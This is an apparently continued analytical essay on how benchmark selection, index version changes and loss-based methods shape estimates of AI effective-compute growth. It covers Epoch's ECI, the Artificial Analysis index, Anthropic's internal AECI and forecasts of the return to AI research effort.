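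The author and the commenter disagreed more about reasoning models. The author counted reasoning training as an ordinary improvement in methods, but the commenter objected that it moves some of the compute from training to answering. The post's sanity check shows how large this shift can be. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about an eleventh of the training compute, a reduction of roughly 46× a year. But it generated around 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. The versions of the two models without this further training were very close in ability, so the longer answers can't account for the whole saving in training compute.

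The author also conceded that the index probably favours recent models, because hardly anyone trained models for agentic work two years earlier, but argued that an index should follow what people use models for. That argument is reasonable for predicting how much compute it will take to train a useful model next year. It is weaker for estimating how much recipes have improved, since models trained with an old recipe score badly on agentic tasks however much compute they get.

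### Why 60× and 6× are not rival answers

The two estimates use different benchmark mixes, but another difference probably matters more. MIRI's post tracks the cheapest model to reach a score that others have already reached, while Ho and colleagues' central estimate tracks the models that set new records. Catching up can be faster, because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's outputs and already knows that the target is achievable. The post includes such distilled models, which Ho and colleagues leave out of their central estimate.

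Ho and colleagues' own matching of later models to earlier ones is a closer comparison, and it gave a median of about 10×. This differs from 16× by a factor of 1.6, whereas 6× and 57× differ by a factor of nearly 10. The two matching exercises still cover different models and pair them differently, and individual estimates vary widely in both, so even the factor of 1.6 could be noise.

Ho and colleagues consider their matching estimates unreliable because the estimates are based on so little data. The MIRI author finds this unconvincing, since the paper's preferred method estimates k from only 12 models. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make matching more reliable. No score in the table has a line fitted to more than eight models.

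The post ended with a forecast meant to settle some of this. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The author predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. The commenter guessed 3 × 10²³, assuming the index would behave fairly regularly over the year. Artificial Analysis changed the index a few weeks later. By September 2026 it was using version 4.3, and it reported that the two leading models scored 53 on that version. Taken literally, the forecast failed because no model had reached 65 with any amount of compute. A fair test would require running the ten old benchmarks on the new models.

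### One index, several mixes

Artificial Analysis has changed the mix of tests in its index often enough that the versions can be treated as separate indices. In early 2025 it used seven tests, none of them agentic: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), two coding tests and two mathematics tests (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The later changes are taken from the company's version history. The last column is a count of all tasks that a model carries out with tools over many steps, including the terminal and repository work that the company classes as coding or science.

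| Version | In use | Agents | Coding | Science | General | Share of agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | February to August 2025 | – | – | – | – | 0% |
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | – | – | – | – | 20% |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | over 25% |
| 4.1 | June to August 2026 | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | 50% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September to October 2026 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
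| 5.0 | from October 2026 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

(Version 5.0 renamed the agents category "knowledge work".)

The category weights are a poor guide to the mix of tasks. Versions 4.0 and 5.0 both give every category 25%, but no evaluation carried over unchanged from 4.0 to 5.0. Agentic tasks have more than half the weight in version 5.0, even though the old agents category fell back to 25%.

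Artificial Analysis removes tests when the best models no longer differ on them. It gave saturation as the reason for dropping IFBench, a test of following instructions, from version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Removing saturated tests is sensible for ranking current models, but it keeps shifting the mix towards tests on which extra compute would do little for an old recipe. An analyst who measured k on each new version would probably find that it keeps shrinking, for reasons that have little to do with the pace of research.

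### What a version change does to scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. Other models' scores fell by different amounts. In the table, Claude Opus 5's earlier score comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which announced version 4.1.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol's comes from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Fall |
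|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 12 |

Opus 5 led Astra by two points on the old version and trails it by two on the new one. An earlier change also affected models unevenly. On 7 June 2026, shortly before version 4.1, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 57.2. Version 4.1 put them at 56 and 46, widening the gap from about four points to ten. If the gap in the logarithm of effective compute is proportional to the gap in points, and k didn't change, a twofold difference in effective compute between the two models would have become more than fivefold.

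Published scores partly explain why Astra gained four points on GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. If the company scales that Elo rating as it scales the one for AA-Briefcase, this gap put Astra about 0.45 index points behind when GDPval-AA had 20% of the weight and about 0.2 behind when it had 10%. Halving the weight therefore helped Astra by roughly 0.2 points. Adding GDP.pdf with a 10% weight gave Astra about 0.4 more, because Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts and Sol did so on 27%.

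The largest known contribution comes from the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which replaced an easier set. Astra solved 56% of them and Sol 37%, a lead that contributes 1.9 points at a weight of 10%. Those figures come from the company's separate index of coding agents, where each model runs in its developer's own agent program, so the lead in the main index may be smaller. Astra may also have led on the older set, in which case the replacement added less than the full lead. Still, replacing one benchmark with a harder one in the same category, a change that category weights don't show, seems to have moved the comparison much more than halving another benchmark's weight.

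A trend line that joins the versions makes matters worse. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and scored 60, and Astra came out in September and scored 53 on the new version. A line from one to the other falls by seven points in three months, or 28 points a year, though Astra beats Fable 5 on both versions. The usual remedy is to pick a model with scores on both versions and shift one series until the two scores agree. The result depends on the model chosen:

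- If Astra itself is the link, the new scores go up by 8 points, and Astra is one point ahead of Fable 5. That is about 4 points a year.
- If Fable 5 is the link, the shift is 10 points and the lead is three points, or 12 a year.
- If GPT-5.6 Sol is the link, the shift is 12 points and the lead is five points, or 20 a year.

Nobody has published a compute slope for this index. If we assume, for illustration, that each point is worth a factor of 1.2 in effective compute, the three links imply growth of about 2×, 9× and 38× a year. Rounding and small grading changes account for some of the difference, and the error from one version change would matter less over several years. But the index's mix changed five times between the end of 2025 and October 2026, and each change needs a link.

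Artificial Analysis now seems to accept that its Intelligence Index is unsuited to measuring progress over time, which it charts with a separate Progress Index fitted by item response theory. The company describes the Progress Index as one scale that stays consistent over time, so that readers can compare models released years apart. This removes the falls in score at each version change, but it also replaces weights published in a table with weights that depend on slopes, noise and missing results, as in the ECI.

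### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic's variant of the ECI, the AECI, comes closest to showing what the same method gives on a very different, mostly internal set of benchmarks. Anthropic introduced it in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests. Anthropic wanted to find out whether its progress was speeding up, as it might if AI systems were doing much of the research.

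For the trend, Anthropic used only the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and left out models that did not advance the company's frontier. It then split the trend at an earlier model and divided the slope after the split by the slope before it. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the split point. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the digest of the card, gives the slopes for these ratios.

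| Trend split at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, since Opus 4.6 was the model just before it. If k is unchanged and effective compute had been growing 10× a year, a ratio of 1.86 implies growth of about 72× a year, and a ratio of 4.28 implies about 19,000×. The second figure isn't credible, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the change in slope would continue.

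Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 fits a line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which rises about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above the line, or five months of progress at that pace. The next model, Opus 4.7, is about 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month of progress and within the error bars. Opus 4.7 isn't included in the slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview.

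The line through Opus 4.6 had a slope of 15.7 in the first card and 13.6 in the second. At least part of the difference seems to come from a mistake in the scale. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that the first card assigned the score of 130 to the second release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's convention assigns it to the first. The second release is the better model, so the same number of points covered a smaller difference in ability and every slope came out steeper. The mistake stretched the scale evenly, so the ratios between slopes are unchanged.

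The similarity between 13.6 points a year and the 14 points of Epoch AI's public index may mean little. Epoch AI warns that absolute slopes are meaningless, and the two indices share at least one fixed point by design. Anthropic's line also covers one company, whereas Epoch's covers the best model from any company. The difference in companies could be hiding a gap between the slopes caused by the benchmark mix.

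METR's time horizon allows a rough comparison between a point on the ECI and a point on the AECI. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted the same relationship to the AECI and predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. That is slightly more than one doubling for a difference of a little under 5 points, so a point represents about the same gain in horizon on both indices. The check covers only METR's tasks, which are mostly software, and METR can't yet confirm the predictions because it has too few tasks longer than 16 hours.

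The AECI still doesn't give a growth rate of effective compute, because nobody has published a k for it. If k were 4 points, roughly its value on the public index, the extra 5.8 points for Mythos Preview would mean about 4 times as much effective compute. With k at 3 or 5, the factor would be about 7 or 3. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the second card, attributes the extra points to the model's size. If that is right, much of the increase in effective compute is physical compute, and the efficiency gain may not have changed.

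The Mythos Preview card names benchmark selection as Anthropic's greatest uncertainty and states that "the IRT method is sensitive to the composition of benchmarks used". It adds that a different reasonable selection could give the model's strengths more or less weight. Anthropic kept the set of benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is also a selection.

Most of those benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so a few hard ones largely determine its score. Anthropic's error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The card also mentions refits without whole families of benchmarks, a more useful test of how the mix affects the result. It reports that the slope ratio was relatively stable but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether removing a family of coding tests, for example, changed the ratio by 5% or 50%.

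The choice of models can also change the trend, even when the benchmarks stay the same. In November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR's figure for the AECI trend is higher than the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

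## Whether one scale can cover all domains

Each of these indices gives a model one number for its general capability. If a single underlying ability drove all benchmark scores, the choice of benchmarks would hardly matter, because each benchmark would be a noisy measurement of the same thing. Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated across models. But most of the evidence compares models from different years and companies, and effective-compute growth also depends on how scores respond when only the compute changes.

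### How much one number explains

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published an aggregate measure of capability in 2024, before the ECI. Ho and colleagues say their method differs from such earlier work in assuming no relationship between scores and training compute or task length.

Ho and colleagues also checked how well their single capability number predicts actual benchmark scores. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. It also predicts METR's time horizons. They fitted a line from the capability number to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, did worse than guessing the average horizon.

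In 2025 Greg Burnham analysed the data behind the ECI in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used principal components analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 among the benchmarks that mattered most, so it looks like general capability. Burnham then compared the components with those in random data of the same shape, and found that the second was borderline significant and the rest were no larger than noise.

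This is good evidence for a strong common factor, but the method favours finding one. Burnham filled each missing score using five similar models, which probably strengthens whatever pattern the data already contain. A skill that only one benchmark tests also can't easily form its own component, so it is treated as noise. The number of factors also varies between studies. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two from 2023, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that cover too few abilities.

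### What one number leaves out

Burnham's second component gives its largest positive weights to The Agent Company (office tasks in a simulated firm), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a computer's desktop), and the factory-building game Factorio. Its largest negative weights go to VideoMME (questions about videos), VPCT (a visual physics test) and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that score highest on the component are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five that score lowest are all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

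Ho and colleagues describe this component as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. Its largest weights are on agentic tasks and computer use and do not include SWE-bench Verified, which suggests a slightly different description.

Ho and colleagues' own prediction errors show a similar pattern by company. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, the photo-location test, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic has optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

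Differences between domains can change over time. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude's lead in software has persisted across most generations, but its deficit in mathematics may be shrinking. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both score within one point of their general ECI, while earlier models were further below it.

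A deficit in mathematics affects Claude's estimated growth rate only if the deficit changes. If it had shrunk by three points over two years, and a point were worth as much compute as in the earlier conversions (k of about 4 points), Claude's annual growth factor for effective compute would be about 1.45 times as large on a mathematics index as on the general one. An index weighted towards mathematics would then show Anthropic catching up faster than a balanced index would.

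### Why high correlations do not make the mix harmless

Burnham describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities must be improved separately, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. He takes the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents did not automatically produce exceptional mathematical ability. He considers the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence.

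In the deep world, the benchmark mix makes no difference to the estimated growth of effective compute. Suppose that general ability rises by s a year and by k for each unit of the logarithm of training compute. A domain that responds twice as strongly to general ability gains 2s a year, but its compute slope also doubles, to 2k. The factor of two cancels, so effective compute grows by a factor of exp(s/k) a year in every domain.

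Now add a second ability that better recipes improve but extra compute does not. It rises by r a year, and a domain depends on it m times as much as on general ability. The growth rate in that domain becomes

exp((s + m r) / k)

If s is 0.4 and r is 0.1 (both invented values) and k is 0.168 (from Ho and colleagues), effective compute grows about 11× a year in a domain that doesn't need the second ability, about 20× where m is 1, and about 36× where m is 2. The second ability improves only a quarter as fast as the first, but it more than triples the growth rate in that last domain.

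A principal components analysis could merge two distinct abilities into one component if both rise steadily over the same years, because newer models would then be better at both. To separate the abilities, we would have to compare models that differ in compute but not in training recipe, and these are rare in the data.

Scores in two domains can correlate almost perfectly even when effective compute grows at very different rates in each, as the invented mathematics and recall domains from earlier show. Suppose 168 models come out evenly over three years, and 12 reference models spanning a tenfold range of compute come out at the start, with the same yearly gains and compute slopes as before. Across all 180 models, the correlation between the two domains is about 0.99, and the first principal component of the standardised scores captures more than 99% of the variance. Yet effective compute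 still grows about 207× a year in mathematics and 4.5× in recall. Ho and colleagues' data have a similar proportion of reference models, with 12 LLaMA models among 179.

Burnham's analysis probably included even fewer reference models. He used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, a rule few small LLaMA models are likely to meet.

### Evidence from thousands of open models

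In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the effect of scale. They analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They compared six factor structures and preferred one with a strong general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size, by 1.05 units for each tenfold increase in parameters.

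The benchmark-specific factors responded to size very differently. For each tenfold increase in size, the factor for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy exam, rose by a further 0.52 units. The factor for GPQA rose by 0.07, and the factor for BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 0.05. Hardy and colleagues conclude that scaling laws are a "vector" of slopes rather than a single number.

If the general and specific factors counted equally in every question, the total slope for MMLU-Pro would be about 1.4 times that for GPQA (1.57 against 1.12). If yearly gains were the same on both benchmarks, growth of 26× a year on GPQA would then correspond to about 10× on MMLU-Pro. This is a rough illustration, because the slopes are measured against model size instead of training compute, and the two factors don't count equally. The direction of the difference agrees with the studies of factual recall.

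Models that the leaderboard marked as using a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to instruction following and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning over stories. These differences are only associations, but if the tuning caused them, the same change in post-training raises effective compute on one benchmark and lowers it on another.

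Their results also show why a high overall correlation is weak evidence that two rankings agree about the best models. The ranking by general factor had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's published ranking. About 90% of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%. Growth rates are usually estimated from the few models that set records, and the two rankings disagree most about those models.

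### The axis-rotation argument

The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay that reported steeper slopes for newer benchmarks uses them to question whether the ECI has measured the same thing throughout its history. Its author notes that benchmark designers want tests that distinguish current and near-future frontier models. From 2024 onwards, designers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began training models for those skills. The index may therefore have shifted towards what new models do well. The author compares this possible shift to the rotation of an axis drawn through a cloud of scores.

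Shifting an index's weight from one domain to another could look like an acceleration. Suppose knowledge improves by a steady 6 points a year and reasoning by a steady 18. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% rises by 8.4 points a year. If the weights reverse, it rises by 15.6. I chose these numbers to approximate Epoch AI's estimates of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after. With k at 4 points in both periods, effective compute growth appears to rise from about 8× to about 49× a year, although neither domain is improving any faster.

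Rotation could explain the whole speed-up only if the real index's weights shifted by a large amount and fairly suddenly. The weights do move towards harder benchmarks as models improve, but nobody has published how quickly they moved in 2024.

The essay's main statistical evidence is that newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about 2 times without the part of the fit that pulls extreme slopes back. Steeper slopes don't create an acceleration by themselves, since the fit accounts for each benchmark's slope when it converts scores into capability. The essay treats them as a symptom of acceleration, because the fit records unusually fast progress on a benchmark as a steep slope.

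A steep slope can also have more ordinary causes. The benchmark's questions may all be about equally hard, which is not evidence about domains. Long tasks can also produce a steep slope, because a model has to get every step right. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time, while one with a 95% success rate per step completes it about 60% of the time.

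### Testing it on the speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI estimated the speed-up from 17 frontier models released between late 2021 and the end of 2025. Its best fit has two straight lines that meet on 8 April 2024, with the second about 1.85 times as steep as the first (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). Two lines score better than one in about 80–90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalises the extra line, so the speed-up is likely but not certain. If k stays at 4 points, the interval for the later slope alone, 13 to 18 points a year, corresponds to growth in effective compute of about 26× to 90× a year.

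Ho and colleagues' method for detecting acceleration gave false positives 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data with no acceleration. On the real data, it found an acceleration factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. Agreement with other measures is therefore important.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each and checked how well they predicted later models.

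| Measure | Did it speed up? | How the rotation argument explains the result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Yes | New benchmarks lean towards reasoning |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes | Newer mathematics benchmarks have steeper slopes |
| METR's time horizons | Yes | Longer tasks have steeper slopes than short ones |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) | No | One benchmark throughout, with a shallow slope |

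Where progress sped up, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast.

The mathematics index is a useful check because what it measures can't shift from knowledge towards mathematics. The essay argues that it can still shift within mathematics. MATH level 5 is the only one of the index's main benchmarks from before 2024, and its slope is 30–40% shallower than those of the others. The author also thinks the mathematics index bends less than the ECI, as the argument would predict, but admits this may be wishful thinking. In any case, reasoning training clearly helped with mathematics, so an acceleration there is expected and is little evidence about other domains.

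The argument about METR's time horizons concerns how METR assembled its tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter are short software actions, and most of the others are longer tasks from a different collection. The author finds that progress sped up at about the point where models finished the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. If the long tasks distinguish more sharply between models, steady progress would produce a bend in the trend at that point. Changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%, although more successes should raise it. This suggests that a single curve doesn't fit both collections well.

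WeirdML is the most informative of the four because progress on it didn't speed up. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, reaches the same result using estimates of how long the tasks would take people. The time horizon doubled about every five months, from roughly 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By my calculation from the published figures, it doubled every 5.3 months up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards, which is only a slight change. Language models estimated the human times, and the creator warns against trusting the absolute values.

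Epoch AI explains the steady trend on WeirdML differently. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a moderate speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

The speed-up in effective compute depends on the mix of benchmarks, whether new benchmarks tilted the index or reasoning training sped up progress in mathematics and software but not on tasks like WeirdML's. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

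Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. In Epoch AI's current data, the best non-reasoning model gained only 0.3 points in the year to February 2024, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, and about 11 points over the next year, ending with GPT-4.5. The comparison exaggerates the change, because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out and the scores have errors of several points. But it suggests that something changed before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. That could be better training, a change in what the index measures, or both.

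### Objections and proposed tests

The essay's fit assumes that the curve relating capability to score has the same shape on every benchmark, so that chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks all relate to general capability in the same way. The author considers this assumption doubtful. If the shape changed gradually as benchmarks got harder, the fit could make steady progress look like an acceleration. The author is less concerned about which curve is used, because replacing the logistic curve with another on every benchmark would change individual scores but probably leave the overall trend much the same. The author drew this distinction in reply to a commenter, who had noted that the essay calls the choice of curve a minor issue but can separate changes in models from changes in benchmarks only by relying on that curve.

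The commenter also asked what evidence would count against the argument and suggested three tests:

- Refit the index with other common curves and see whether the speed-up survives.
- Score each model only on benchmarks that existed before it.
- Let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before it and models released after it.

The second test most directly addresses the worry that designers build benchmarks around current models. But older benchmarks saturate, and companies have had longer to train models to do well on them. If the speed-up still appeared, it could be due to that training.

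The author expected the speed-up to survive a change of curve and to shrink only mildly when the benchmarks were restricted, but wouldn't treat either result as confirmation. A speed-up that depended on the curve would be much stronger evidence against the argument than either expected result would be for it. This is a fair view of how informative the tests are, but the expected mild shrinkage weakens the argument, because it would make rotation a correction to the trend and not its main cause.

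The author's suggestions include refitting on benchmarks with similar slopes, and rating each benchmark by how much multi-step reasoning it needs, then reweighting the index to see whether the bend disappears. The second is close to the reweighting test described earlier, and is most relevant to effective compute if k is refitted too. Even a clear result would leave room for disagreement, because reasoning may matter more at higher levels of capability, in which case the index should shift towards reasoning.

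### METR's results inside the index

METR's time horizons have become harder to use as confirmation of the ECI because Epoch AI now lists METR Time Horizons among the index's 59 benchmarks. Comparing the two therefore partly compares METR's results with themselves. The list also includes WeirdML.

Including METR's results in the ECI probably has little direct effect on its trend. Suppose they had 10% of the weight in the frontier models' scores and nothing else in the index sped up. The 40% acceleration in METR's horizons would then raise the index's trend by about 4%, far short of the 85–90% that Epoch AI found. The overlap matters more for correlations between ECI and time horizons, because it pulls each model's ECI towards its time horizon, especially for models with few other scores.

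Epoch AI could remove the overlap between its index and METR's results by refitting the index without them before comparing the two. They would still not be fully independent, because both rely heavily on software tasks, and companies have trained their models extensively on such tasks.

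## Whether any benchmark mix gives a rate that is not arbitrary

A growth rate is arbitrary to the extent that another analyst, making equally defensible choices, would get a very different one. An analyst could try to avoid this by using a rule to set the weights, measuring something other than benchmark scores, or not reporting a single rate. Each of these approaches removes some of the choices but not all of them.

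### Leaving the weights to the statistical fit

A fitted index takes its weights from the data. Once researchers have chosen the benchmarks and the statistical method, they can't raise the weight of mathematics because they dislike the result. The index still depends on which benchmarks they chose.

Ho and colleagues drew their 38 benchmarks from a collection that gives priority to tests that capture economically valuable tasks, are not yet saturated and are used by many researchers. Tests that the collection's maintainers run themselves must also be easy to run. These criteria are sensible for comparing current models, but two of them depend on what those models can do. Whether a test is saturated depends on how well the best models score, and researchers mostly use tests on which current models score neither very low nor perfectly. As models improve, the index therefore shifts towards tasks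 that current models can almost do.

The fit also gives more weight to benchmarks that agree with one another. A benchmark gets a high weight if its scores rise steeply and predictably with general capability, but the fit infers general capability from the same list of benchmarks. If somebody adds ten mathematics tests and refits, the estimated capability moves towards mathematical ability. The mathematics tests then track it more closely, and a lone test of something else looks noisy. A benchmark's weight therefore reflects how typical it is of the list, which has little to do with how much it matters.

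Including every published benchmark would make the list reproducible, but each field's weight would then depend on how many people write tests for it, and people write tests where companies are making progress. Ho and colleagues concede in a footnote that their framework leaves open which benchmarks to pay attention to.

### Training loss instead of benchmarks

A more radical answer is to drop benchmarks and use the loss, which measures how badly a language model does the task it learns from, predicting the next token of a text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often report its exponential, called perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Loss has a natural unit and doesn't saturate the way an exam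 does, so researchers could compare models from 2012 to 2023 on the same texts.

The 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, which found the eight-month halving time, starts from a scaling law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the error from limited model size, and the second is the error from limited data. The study assumes that better recipes act like extra parameters and extra data, both growing exponentially over time, so a later model with the same N and D has a lower loss. Training compute is about 6ND, so the fit can be used to convert the improvement into a saving in compute.

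The estimated doubling time for efficiency is 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), a gain of about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). Physical training compute doubled roughly every six months over the same period, or about 4× a year. Multiplying the two annual rates gives growth in effective compute of about 11× a year, compared with 26× from the capability index. However, the loss-based and index-based figures cover different years, and the loss data end before the first reasoning models.

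The estimate now depends on the choice of text, as it did before on the choice of benchmarks. Two of the study's three text collections come from Wikipedia and share the same test set, so the result depends heavily on how well models predict an encyclopaedia. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3, while keeping the total amount fixed, lowered perplexity on the Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better recipes lowers perplexity by about 10%. This one change of training data therefore lowered perplexity by as much as nearly four years of better recipes, and the figure would have been different on another kind of text.

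The estimated rate also depends on the level of loss. The study looked directly for later models that matched three older ones with less compute. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months at the loss of Megatron-LM (about 1.7× a year), every 5.9 months at that of GPT-2 (about 4.1×) and every 6.9 months at that of Gopher (about 3.3×).

The main estimate also has statistical problems. According to Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress, recalculating with updated data widened its interval to 1.5× to 64× a year. The study also assumes that all developers have equally good recipes at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

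### Loss and the scale of training

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a different difficulty, because in its experiment, mentioned earlier, the Transformer's advantage over an older type of network, the LSTM, grew with training compute. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the compute saving is over 20,000×, but the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower. At the compute levels of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain on a log scale. Most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling.

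*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this result to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. Suppose developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and never changed the recipe again. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as training runs got larger, the loss-based method would still record another 10× of progress by 2025. The essay puts the real improvement in learning algorithms over a well-tuned Transformer since 2018 at no more than about 10×, or roughly 30% a year.

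The extra 10× is still correct under the definition of effective compute, because an LSTM would need that much more compute to match the larger Transformer. But it is a mistake to read the 10× as the result of a steady stream of inventions and to expect similar gains if training runs stop growing.

Loss also leaves out post-training, and even within pre-training, better data probably improves benchmark scores without improving perplexity, according to the essay. Its example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay's guess is that this 600-fold saving combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning software to the hardware and 8× from better data. If the 8× doesn't show up in the loss, a loss-based estimate would miss almost half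 of the software gain on a log scale. The loss-based rate describes pre-training reasonably well up to 2023, but it can't replace a benchmark index for the years since.

### Weighting by purpose

Weights are easier to justify once the analyst has a particular use in mind. Someone who wants to know how quickly AI is becoming useful to employers could weight each kind of work by what employers spend on it. Wage statistics could supply those weights, so the analyst would not have to choose, for example, between 50% and 60% for mathematics. The tests could include OpenAI's GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects.

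Someone forecasting the automation of AI research needs different weights, because AI research involves a lot of code and mathematics and little general knowledge. The table applies two invented sets of weights to the invented growth rates from earlier (207× a year for mathematics, 7× for coding and 4.5× for recall).

| Purpose | Mathematics | Coding | Recall | Implied growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
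| Office work | 10% | 30% | 60% | about 7× |
| AI research | 40% | 50% | 10% | about 15× |

Each rate is right for its own purpose. A forecaster who uses the wrong one will be off by a factor of two after one year and almost nine after three.

The difference matters most in the debate over automated AI research, where the central quantity is the return to research effort, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies training efficiency by 2^r. AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement if r is above 1, but the feedback dies out if r is below 1. Epoch AI's newsletter post notes that existing estimates of r assume an efficiency gain of 3× a year, the loss-based figure. The post's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

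For a given growth in research effort, r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain, so replacing 3× with 10× multiplies r by about 2.1. An estimate of 0.6 would become about 1.3, crossing the threshold of 1, and the whole interval would become about 0.4 to 2.1. The post also gives a reason to lower r: if much of the measured gain comes from larger training runs, less of it should be credited to research effort. But a forecaster who takes the efficiency gain from an index dominated by office tasks or photo-guessing games could put r on the wrong side of 1 because of an arbitrary choice of benchmarks.

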